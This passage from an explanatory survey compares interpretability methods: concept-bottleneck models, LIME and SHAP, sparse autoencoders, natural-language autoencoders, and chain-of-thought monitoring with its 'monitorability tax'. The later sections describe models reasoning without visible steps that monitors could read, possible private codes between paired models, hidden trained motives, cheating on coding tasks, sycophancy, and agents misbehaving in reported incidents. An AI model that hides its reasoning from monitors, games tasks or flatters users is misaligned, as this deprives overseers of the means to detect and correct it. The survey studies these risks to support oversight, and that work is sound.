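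The range of the comparison is also narrower than the paper's "three orders of magnitude" suggests. Computation varied by a factor of about 17 among the opaque models and about 31 among the concept models, and the two ranges overlap by only a factor of ten. The experiment covers three orders of magnitude only if one includes Steerling-8B, which used about 250 times as much computation as the largest of the other concept models and has no opaque counterpart.

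A second formula, fitted to the same runs, estimates the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. The estimate was 1.94 for the diffusion models with concepts (90% interval 0.14 to 2.47) and 2.66 for those without (1.95 to 2.84). These estimates are much too uncertain to establish what happens at the frontier. The formula predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well, at 2.61 compared with an actual 2.72. This suggests that developers can plan a concept model's training from small runs, as they do with ordinary models, but it does not show how well an opaque model would have done.

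The evidence supports a modest version of the claim. Madsen and colleagues found no sign that the concept module's penalty grows with model size over the range they tested, and the module adds far less computation than sparse weights do. Extending these results to models hundreds of times larger is still extrapolation.

### Measures of interpretability that improve with size

More surprisingly, the concept models seemed to become more interpretable as they grew. All four of Guide Labs' measures improved with more computation: how well the model detected known concepts, how little the known and unknown parts overlapped, the concept contribution, and how well the tokens each concept favoured matched its name. A language model rated this match from 1 to 5, and Steerling-8B averaged 3.77.

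Computation alone explained about half to three quarters of the variation in these measures. Larger models were better at detecting concepts and keeping the two parts separate, while more training text mainly improved the match between concepts and tokens. A developer with a fixed budget therefore cannot optimise all four measures at once.

Steerling-8B's detection error of 0.002 is hard to interpret because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, almost all of which are absent from any given passage. If a passage has about eight labels, as in one test of the labelling model, a program that ignored the text and gave every concept the same tiny probability would also have an error of about 0.002. The release post has better evidence that detection works. Guide Labs tested how well the model ranked passages with a concept above passages without it, and the model scored a ROC-AUC of 96.2%.

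On the measure of overlap, Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B did better than predicted, scoring 1.55 instead of 2.16 (lower is better), but that prediction used computation alone. Their other formula, which took account of model size and training text and fitted the small models better, predicted 0.62, so by that standard Steerling-8B did much worse than expected. Overlap may improve with scale, but the improvement did not survive instruction tuning, which raised the score to 2.86.

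### Comparisons with other small models

Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 and the other six averaged 57.8, which is the basis for the claim that it comes within about 10% of models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. It beat two of the six, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, which were each trained with about twice as much computation as Steerling-8B.

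The results behind the average vary widely. LLaDA 8B, which scored 61.8, is probably the closest comparison, because it is also a diffusion model and used only about twice as much computation as Steerling-8B. OLMo 2 7B, which used about four times as much, scored 67.3. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Steerling-8B scored 8.0% and LLaDA 31.4%. After instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 on six benchmarks, about a quarter below the average of the five models in that comparison.

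Much of this gap may have causes other than the concepts. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge several mistakes in the main training run, including using too little mathematics and code and a schedule that hid too much of the text late in training. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell in the second half of the run and recovered only after they changed the schedule. The other models also had different data and fine-tuning. To isolate the effect of the concepts, Guide Labs would have to train the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same data without the concept module. So far, the comparison shows that a model with a concept module can be useful, though it performs well below the strongest models of 2026.

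### Whether the named concepts do the work

A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, made a more basic objection when Guide Labs released the model in February 2026. Its author called the method an obvious example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signal that people use to inspect it. A model trained this way may learn to produce the right signal without changing how it reaches its decisions. Steerling-8B could then activate "state elections" whenever the text had that label, while something else determined the next word. The author had read only the company's blog and asked interpretability researchers for their views.

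In the later paper, Madsen and colleagues give a partial answer. They argue that the concepts are part of the computation because each active concept adds a known amount to the score of every token. They treat the accuracy of a concept's name as a separate question. If a concept called "sports" also encoded gender, its reported contribution to a score would still be correct, but its name would mislead the reader. They accept that such leakage can happen and tried to limit it by sometimes replacing the model's own concept activations with the true labels during training. In a small test, phasing out this replacement too early reduced the match between concepts and tokens from about 3.7 to 2.6.

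This answers the objection only for the final step of the computation. A named concept contributes to the score, but the residual and the unknown concepts can contribute too, and they may carry the information that decides between two likely words. The split also does not explain why a concept became active. That depends on the 32 layers before the concept module, which are as hard to interpret as those of any other model. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim the whole model is understandable, and Guide Labs calls it "not a fully transparent model".

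Steering is a more direct test. If the model uses a concept's direction, adding more of that direction should make it write about the concept. This worked only partly in the first version of Steerling-8B. Steering made the concept appear more strongly than asking for it in the prompt did, but the writing was worse, and about a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the steering. The researchers then trained the model to respond to steering, by rewarding it for activating the added concept and for using words typical of it. The combined score for concept and quality rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2, about the same as prompting had achieved with the earlier version.

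This makes the model easier to control, but it is weak evidence against the objection. A model may have learned to write about elections when someone adds the "elections" direction, but it may not rely on that direction when nobody intervenes. Concepts can also interfere with one another, because the module has 134,928 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions and they cannot all be perpendicular. When the researchers subtracted a concept for academic publishing, the scores of unrelated words such as "breakpoints" rose, and the researchers had to add a rule to prevent this.

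Guide Labs also offers to trace outputs to training data. In its release post, the company promised to show the training data that "drove the output". In the later paper, Madsen and colleagues describe a search for passages whose representations resemble that of the output, and they do not claim that those passages influenced it. If Steerling-8B wrote a false statement about an applicant's legal rights, the search might find similar passages about lending law, but removing them from the training data might not have prevented the error.

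All the evidence on Steerling-8B's performance and interpretability comes from Guide Labs, which built the model and offers it to customers. But the company has released the model's weights, so outsiders can check the central claim. They could adapt Debot and Marra's test by replacing both the unknown concepts and the residual with values that do not depend on the input, then counting how often the model still predicts the same word.

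## Explaining a model after training

Sparse weights and named concepts both change the model itself. A developer can instead leave the model as it is and explain it after training. This preserves its performance, but the explanation may not accurately describe how the model works. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer interpretable models where people can build them, but acknowledge that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for language models.

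### Whether an explanation can be both simple and right

Rudin, who also co-wrote *Position*, gave the best-known argument against this strategy in her paper on high-stakes decisions. If an explanation always matched the model, people could use the explanation instead of the model. So if a model is too complicated to follow, an explanation that is simple enough to follow must be wrong somewhere. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, make the same argument in their definitions, where a perfectly faithful and complete explanation would equal the model, which would then no longer be a black box.

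Suppose a lender explains its tree ensemble with a small decision tree that reaches the same decision for 90% of applicants. Out of 100,000 applicants, 10,000 would get reasons for a decision that the ensemble did not make. Even for the other 90,000, the reasons may be wrong. The ensemble might rely on zip codes while the small tree relies on income, and the two models would usually agree because richer people tend to live in certain areas.

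This argument applies to explanations that are meant to cover everything the model does, but many explanations have a narrower aim. The statement "you would have got this loan with a debt ratio below 35%" can be exactly true even though it could not replace the model, and the lender can check it by running the model on the changed application. By contrast, a printout of all the model's parameters has perfect fidelity but is useless to the applicant.

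A partial explanation can therefore be faithful, as long as its user knows what it leaves out. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers should first decide what an explanation is for, such as finding bugs, auditing a model or supporting a decision, and then test whether it serves that purpose. They think researchers rarely do this. They had a language model answer questions about 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve.

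### Why LIME and SHAP can disagree

Feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in a prediction. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, define that share differently.

LIME makes many altered copies of an applicant's record, runs the opaque model f on each copy z, and fits a simple model g, usually a weighted sum, to the results. It minimises

Σ closeness(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + complexity(g)

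so that g imitates f best for records similar to the applicant's. The weights in g are the explanation. SHAP instead starts from a typical record and switches in the applicant's values one at a time. It notes how much each value changes the prediction and averages the changes over different orders.

In an invented example, a model predicts a 30% risk of default for anyone who has late payments, a high debt ratio or both, and 10% for everyone else. The applicant has both. SHAP compares her with someone who has neither. If SHAP adds her late payments first, they raise the predicted risk by 20 points and her high debt ratio adds nothing; reversing the order swaps these contributions. SHAP averages the two orders, so each feature gets 10 points. LIME can give a different result. If it uses only copies of her record with one feature changed, the prediction never changes, so both features get zero.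 If it gives all four combinations of the features equal weight, each feature gets 10 points, as with SHAP.

Both methods are correct by their own definitions. But an applicant who saw two contributions of 10 points might pay off her debts and expect her risk to fall to 20%, when it would stay at 30%. If she saw two zeros, she might conclude that neither problem mattered. Neither explanation includes the useful fact that she must fix both problems.

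Moshkovitz and colleagues cite several studies in which explanation methods were unreliable or highly sensitive to arbitrary design choices. In their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, about 71% had used feature attribution, and between them they named 16 techniques. Just over half had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, while 29% mentioned rigorous research behind it. About 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

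Most respondents still found explanations helpful. The sample was small, and people with good experiences may have been more likely to answer, but a developer can use even a rough explanation to find a bug and then confirm it with other tests. A loan applicant has no such tests to check the explanation she is given. The lender could also choose the explanation method that gave the most acceptable reasons, and the applicant would probably never find out.

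### How a sparse autoencoder works

LIME and SHAP need only a model's inputs and outputs, whereas a sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the model's internal activations. It is meant to undo superposition by rewriting a vector in which features are mixed together as a combination of a few separate features.

Researchers first run the language model on a large body of text and record the vector x that one layer produces at each token. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, turns x into a much longer list of feature activations f, most of which should be zero. Its second half, the decoder, turns the list back into a vector:

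f = max(0, W x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

W, D, b and c are parameters that the autoencoder learns. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction, the autoencoder's attempt to copy x. A common version of the training loss is

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty for activating features. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at once to copy x, and the result would be no easier to read than the original.

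In an invented example, an autoencoder reconstructs the vector (0.9, 0.5) with λ set to 0.2. One feature has the direction (1, 0) and another has (0.6, 0.8). With activations of 0.6 and 0.5, they add up to (0.9, 0.4), which leaves a squared error of 0.01. The penalty is 0.2 × (0.6 + 0.5) = 0.22, so the loss is 0.23. A third feature could supply the missing 0.1 and reduce the error to zero, but the penalty, and so the loss, would rise to 0.24. The autoencoder therefore does better by leaving the small error uncorrected. λ determines how much accuracy it gives up to describe the vector with fewer features.

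Some newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the largest activations at each token. In either design, the features are unlabelled, so a researcher or a language model has to describe each one from the texts that activate it most. The explanation can therefore lose fidelity both when the autoencoder fails to copy the vector and when the description doesn't fit the feature.

A low reconstruction error is not enough to show that an autoencoder is good. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the error falls predictably as developers use more computing power for training, but warns against comparing the errors of autoencoders with different numbers of features, because one with more features can reconstruct a vector more easily. Reconstruction is also only a means of finding the features, since people already have the original vector.

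### Turning lost fidelity into lost performance

Researchers can find out how much the reconstruction misses by putting it back into the model. They stop the language model at the chosen layer, replace x with x̂, let the remaining layers finish, and measure how much worse the model predicts text:

added loss = prediction loss with x̂ − prediction loss with x

Nobody uses the altered model, so its poor performance doesn't affect users. The increase in loss measures how much the explanation leaves out, in the same unit developers use to evaluate the model itself.

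In 2024 OpenAI applied this test to GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, passing the model's activity through the autoencoder made it perform like a model trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power. OpenAI also found many of the features hard to interpret and had no good way to check the interpretations.

The same result can sound much better in other units. Suppose a model's prediction loss is 2.00, and it rises to 10.00 when researchers delete a layer's output but only to 2.30 when they replace that output with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The reconstruction has avoided 7.70 of the 8.00-point increase, so the autoencoder is said to recover 96% of the loss. But the loss is still 15% higher than the original. On the scaling curve that Guide Labs fitted to its small opaque next-token models, training with a tenth of the computing power raises the loss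 by the same percentage.

The added loss is also an average over ordinary text, so it does not help someone who wants to explain a rare and dangerous behaviour find out whether the autoencoder misses the features involved.

### Tests against simple baselines

Even an incomplete set of features could be useful if it helped people do something they could not do otherwise. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with probes. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict the answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They collected 113 data sets of this kind, trained probes mainly on Gemma-2-9B, one of the models in the loan test, and measured performance by ROC-AUC.

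The ordinary probes used the whole activity vector, while the autoencoder probes used only the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. If those features matched real concepts, the autoencoder probes should have needed fewer examples and been harder to mislead.

Kantamneni and colleagues imagined two practitioners who each try several methods and keep the one that does best on validation data. Only one of them could choose autoencoder probes. With plenty of balanced data, that practitioner chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse overall than the other. The autoencoder probes also gave no meaningful improvement when the researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples or made one answer rare.

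Two further tests compared a single autoencoder probe with logistic regression on the whole vector. In one, the researchers flipped up to half the training labels, and the autoencoder probe did no better. In the other, they changed the kind of text between training and testing, and the autoencoder probe often did worse.

The readable features helped explain some of these failures. One probe had learned to recognise the phrase "living room" in English sentences and was then tested in another language. Its eight features included one for mentions of living rooms and another for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the probe's score by 0.024. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could produce similar insights into bad data and misleading correlations.

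Researchers at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion. In March 2025 they announced that they would give sparse autoencoders lower priority, after the features did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues described a wider shift at the company in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they could measure progress. Three of the eight had also worked on the probing study, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

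Probes have a large advantage in these tests because someone has already decided what to look for and labelled examples of it. A sparse autoencoder might still help an investigator who does not know what to look for. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 presented a variant of the sparse autoencoder that averages activity over a whole turn of a conversation.

### The case against complete explanations

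Sparse autoencoders belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour through its neurons, features and circuits. The 2025 AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety) and Laura Hiscott, argues that the goal itself is a mistake.

Their main argument resembles Rudin's. The parameters of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. The explanation is therefore about a billion times smaller than the model. If such a short description captured what the model does, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. The description would also probably leave out the unusual cases in which a model is most likely to fail.

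Hendrycks and Hiscott also judge the field by its record, calling the returns on its research "roughly nonexistent". Some saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a decision, barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, but those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather systems without following individual molecules. Researchers can already strengthen or weaken such patterns to make a model more honest, for example.

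In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the field on the assumption that trained networks contain implicit explanations, which people can extract and understand. They also hold that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question. Hendrycks and Hiscott consider it unproven that networks contain processes simple enough for people to understand. The nine-edge circuit for closing quotation marks in OpenAI's sparse model suggests that such processes exist in some cases, but that model was small and OpenAI had trained it to have simple internal workings.

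The comparison between a terabyte and a paragraph is also a weaker objection to explanations with a narrow purpose. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had argued for interpretability in an essay a month earlier. His reasons included legal requirements that some decisions be explainable, and models that predict DNA and protein data well without giving biologists any insight. A biologist could learn something from a correct explanation of one pattern, even if the rest of the model stayed opaque. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, since an investigator who explains one behaviour at a time has to know which behaviours to ask about.

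More recent work gives some support to both sides. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the ordinary neurons of language models, without training an autoencoder or any other tool. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, as in the probing study, but steering models with them worked about as well as using trained methods. The neurons also helped to show that most of the tested "unlearning" methods, which developers use to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a developer who only asked the model questions could easily have concluded that it was gone.

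### Translating internal activity into text

A feature in a sparse autoencoder still needs someone to interpret it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list of features with ordinary prose. They made two copies of the language model. One, the verbalizer, receives an activity vector and writes a few paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the vector. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which they measure as

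share explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean vector)

Always guessing the mean would score 0, and a perfect copy would score 1. The finished systems for three of Anthropic's Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score does not require the text to be true or even readable, so the verbalizer and the reconstructor could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discouraged this by training the verbalizer to write summaries, then penalising it for drifting too far from its earlier style. To check for a code, they paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

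The explanations still contained many false statements. For one input about Korean historical records, the explanation named a chronicle that the text did not mention. General themes were right more often than details, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were right more often than isolated ones. The rate of false statements did not fall during training, even as reconstruction improved. A false statement on the right theme can apparently still help the reconstructor, so a high reconstruction score does not make any particular sentence reliable.

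Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested some explanations by changing the model's activity. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation of its activity at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activity. The model then ended the poem with the new rhyme about half the time. So the explanation had captured some, but not all, of what influenced the output.

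The method has also solved a practical problem. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the foreign language long before the answer began, often before anything in the question suggested it. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples that paired a question translated into English with an untranslated answer. They could check this conclusion without relying on the explanations.

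In a more controlled test, an automated investigator had to discover a hidden motive that Anthropic had deliberately trained into a model, without seeing the training data that created it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an account for general readers, reports that the investigator succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. The new tool was clearly better than the alternatives, but the investigator still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

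The tool also needs a lot of computing power. Developers must train two copies of the model, and the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens about each vector it reads. At 300 tokens per vector, explaining a single layer for a 1,000-token document would take 300,000 tokens. Anthropic considers it impractical to read every token of a long transcript this way. Other tools use less computing power but read out much less. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for October describes an improved "lens" that uses a single linear map per layer to list the concepts a model represents partway through its computation.

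### Priorities at the end of 2026

Researchers still disagree about how much of a model they should try to explain. The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues distinguishes six approaches to studying models' inner workings, including an "ambitious" one that aims at complete understanding and a "pragmatic" one that aims at particular safety problems. It also lists several known failures of sparse autoencoders. For example, two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points may find different features, just as attribution methods may disagree with one another. One risk of this research, according to the survey, is that a partial or incorrect explanation may give people false confidence that a model is safe.

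Anthropic's interpretability team had long pursued the ambitious approach. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but was finding it tractable to translate internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for its own models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

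Lindsey also argues that examining models' internal activity is urgent, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers who monitor a model by reading what it writes may therefore miss more of what it computes.

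## Reasoning that models write out in words

Until recently, written reasoning seemed to be an exception to the trade-off between performance and interpretability. Sparse weights and named concepts tend to reduce performance or require more computing power. But when a language model writes out a chain of thought before answering, it solves harder problems, and people can read the text. In this section, performance means the share of test problems that a model solves, unless stated otherwise.

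### Why writing out steps helps

An ordinary language model passes each token once through its stack of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next token. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to store intermediate results, which it can do by writing them down, because every token it writes becomes part of its input. To multiply 47 by 36, it can write 47 × 30 = 1,410, then 47 × 6 = 282, and add them to get 1,692.

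Users of earlier chatbots had to tell the model to "think step by step" to get written reasoning. Developers now train reasoning models to produce it through reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that the resulting text should be informative because training favours reasoning that helps the model reach the right answer and does not penalise what it writes along the way.

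A chain of thought is a good explanation of a model's answer only if the model needs it to reach that answer. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that on a sufficiently hard task the chain of thought is a necessary part of the computation. On an easy task, the model may reach its answer without the chain of thought, which may then be a rationalisation. The same model's chain of thought can therefore be close to an intrinsically interpretable computation on a hard problem and a post-hoc explanation on an easy one.

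In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called readable reasoning a "new and fragile" opportunity for AI safety. They advised developers to consider how their decisions about a model would affect the readability of its reasoning.

### Legible, complete and faithful

Suppose a language model writes that an applicant has a high debt ratio and two late payments, that such borrowers often default, and that the lender should refuse the loan. The reasoning is legible if a loan officer can follow it. It is complete if the officer could reach the same recommendation from it without supplying any important step. It is faithful if the model relied on those facts. A model that had relied on the applicant's zip code could write the same text, which would be legible and complete but not faithful.

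Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind measure legibility and completeness, which they call coverage. They do not measure faithfulness, because nobody can read a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with the text. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on both measures. Legibility gets a 4 if the user could easily follow all of the text and it is in the user's language. Coverage gets a 4 if the text contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the answer. Wrong turns do not lower either score as long as the necessary steps are there.

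They scored only correct answers to hard problems, so that a model would not lose marks for transparency when it made a confused attempt at a problem beyond its ability. To check the scores, they garbled some of the texts, which lowered legibility, and deleted steps from others, which lowered coverage. Across five models, average legibility ranged from 97.3% of the maximum (Alibaba's Qwen3 235B) to 99.9% (Gemini 2.5 Flash), and average coverage from 95.3% (Qwen3) to 99.4% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). DeepSeek-R1 sometimes switched to Chinese, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B sometimes gave a solution that its reasoning had never mentioned.

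A language model awarded these high scores, not the users whose understanding they are meant to represent. The researchers got similar results when they used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, but this does not rule out a bias shared by Gemini models. The scores also apply to the full internal reasoning, while many users see only a summary of it.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, argue that readers don't need complete faithfulness. A model doing long multiplication may skip writing that 2 × 2 = 4, and a reader who knows this can still follow. They aim instead for monitorability, which is how well someone can use the reasoning to predict or detect properties of the model's behaviour. This is a sensible standard for catching errors and misconduct. It also suits the loan applicant, who isn't harmed if the model leaves out some arithmetic but is harmed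 if it leaves out that her zip code affected the decision.

### The monitorability tax

OpenAI's 2025 study measured monitorability with 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. In some, the researchers changed the model's situation, for example by adding a hint to a question, and tested whether a second language model, the monitor, could identify from the model's reasoning why its answer had changed. In others, human experts listed the ways to solve a problem, and the monitor had to detect which steps the model had taken. The rest tested whether the monitor could predict a property of the result, such as whether the model had cheated on a coding task.

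The main score, as Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, define it, is

g-mean² = (share of true cases the monitor flags) × (share of other cases it clears)

If the monitor flags 80 of 100 answers that relied on a hint and clears 90 of 100 that did not, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flagged everything would score 0, and one that flagged half the answers at random would score about 0.25.

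OpenAI found that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned at greater length. In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought was much more effective than looking only at the model's actions and answers. One exception was a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users to please them, where monitorability was very low.

The researchers then looked at what must be given up to get reasoning that is easier to monitor. They trained a series of models whose pre-training computation varied by a factor of about 100, gave each the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding problems, and ran them with different amounts of reasoning. They compared monitorability between models with the same average pass rate on three benchmarks. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match the pass rate of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor.

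The smaller model needed more computing power to do this, and OpenAI calls the extra computation a monitorability tax. For example, a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion operations per token, so an answer with 1,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 200 trillion. A model with 20 billion parameters needs a fifth as many per token, but if it has to write 10,000 tokens to do equally well, it uses about 400 trillion operations, twice as many as the larger model.

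OpenAI also uses the term for a loss of performance. A developer could instead use the extra 200 trillion operations to let the larger model reason for longer, and it would then do slightly better than the smaller one. OpenAI describes this loss as small and the gain in monitorability as large. The size of the tax depends on the two models and on how long each one reasons.

The researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend in monitorability, so chance differences between training runs may have affected the comparison. The benchmarks also resembled the training problems. The calculation leaves out waiting time, which could matter to a doctor who needs an answer during an appointment.

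OpenAI also tried asking models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint meaningfully. This helped the monitor mostly when it could read the model's new reasoning as well as its new answer. An applicant who asks a chatbot why it advised against her loan may therefore learn less from its reply than an auditor could from the reasoning behind it.

### Training models to be easier to check

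OpenAI had found a similar trade-off in 2024, when Kirchner and colleagues trained models to write solutions to school mathematics problems that others could check. They had noticed that training a model only for correct answers could make its solutions harder to follow. In their prover-verifier game, a strong model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, judged whether they were correct. The prover was rewarded in some rounds for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in others for wrong solutions that it accepted, so that the verifier learned to spot subtle mistakes. People working under time pressure became better at judging the solutions that the prover wrote when it was rewarded for correct ones. But the resulting model was less accurate than one trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers called a legibility tax.

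Earlier studies reported that ordinary reinforcement learning made reasoning easier to monitor in the first stages of training without anyone aiming for it, a "free gift". More recently, Xiong and colleagues trained two small models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, on different kinds of problems and found that the gain depended on the data. Over the first 300 training steps, the best g-mean² rose by 0.17 with instruction-following tasks, by 0.11 with mathematics and by only 0.06 with science. Over the next 500 steps, monitorability fell slightly with mathematics and did not change with science, while a mixture of all the data raised it by another 0.09. The early figures use the best score within the first 300 steps, which makes the early gains look larger and the later ones smaller.

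Xiong and colleagues also found that becoming better at the tasks did not reliably make a model easier to monitor, and that performance and monitorability sometimes moved in opposite directions. They attribute the gains in monitorability mainly to less varied responses and greater attention to the user's prompt. More monitorable models did not seem to rely more on their written reasoning, and their answers often drew less on it. A monitor can therefore get better at predicting what a model does even if the written reasoning has not become a more faithful account of how the model does it.

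Small changes in these scores can mislead. To test a hint, OpenAI runs the model 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it, then takes the difference between the two rates of the hinted behaviour. Even if the hint has no effect, chance will make the difference positive about half the time, and the monitor is then expected to find an influence that does not exist. Guan and colleagues traced an apparent fall in monitorability late in one large training run to this problem. They now use some of the runs to decide whether a hint had an effect and the rest to calculate the score.

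Developers could also train for monitorability directly, as *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes. They would have to choose the reward carefully, because Xiong and colleagues cite several studies in which using a monitor's verdict as a reward made reasoning less monitorable. Guan and colleagues say OpenAI tries to avoid strong direct pressure on its models' chains of thought.

### Harder problems without written steps

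All these measurements come from models that had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. Newer models need to do this less. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., November 2026) links the change to pre-training. The study measured pre-training performance by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the prediction loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Models with lower perplexity before further training were better at reasoning without a chain of thought.

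Some changes to the network's design had the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a forum post that collects evidence for the link with perplexity, mentions reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. A looped transformer passes a token through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes anything.

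OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what its chain of thought contains. The researchers call this control and the ability to reason without writing imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. If so, the trade-off applies to written reasoning after all, because developers train models to lower prediction loss.

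The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, has measured how well models reason without writing out their steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was problems that would take an estimated 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

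A model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out its reasoning when allowed to, and the text may be accurate. But readers can no longer infer from a correct answer to a 20-minute problem that the model used the steps it wrote. Deciding on a single loan application probably takes less reasoning than such a problem, although the institute's estimate is for mathematics and may not apply to loan decisions.

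Developers' own tests suggest that the decline is also occurring in practice. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon less monitorable than its predecessors, and that OpenAI found a marked drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported that safety researchers had already said in September that Astra reasons less in visible text. But Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, notes that models may be getting safer even as they become harder to monitor.

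Written reasoning still has some use. According to 凤凰网科技, the reasoning of OpenAI's agents remained transparent when they misbehaved in the incidents OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

Better performance can therefore make written reasoning more or less informative, depending on where the improvement comes from. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, letting a given model reason for longer made it easier to monitor. Better pre-training makes models harder to monitor, and this effect appears to be the stronger of the two in the newest models. A developer who wants informative reasoning may increasingly have to choose a weaker model and let it write more, so the monitorability tax could be higher for the models of late 2026 than it was when measured in 2025.

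## Experiments on whether explanations improve people's decisions

Written reasoning, like any other explanation, prevents an error only if someone reads it and acts on it. In many high-stakes settings, a person makes the final decision and uses the model's output only as advice. A doctor may reject a suggested diagnosis, and a loan officer may approve an applicant whom the model classifies as risky. In this section, performance therefore means the accuracy of the final decisions, which depends on both the model and the person using it.

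### The accuracy of the person and the model together

Suppose a model is right in a share a of cases. Its user wrongly overrides a share o of its correct answers, and catches and corrects a share c of its errors. Then

joint accuracy = a × (1 − o) + (1 − a) × c

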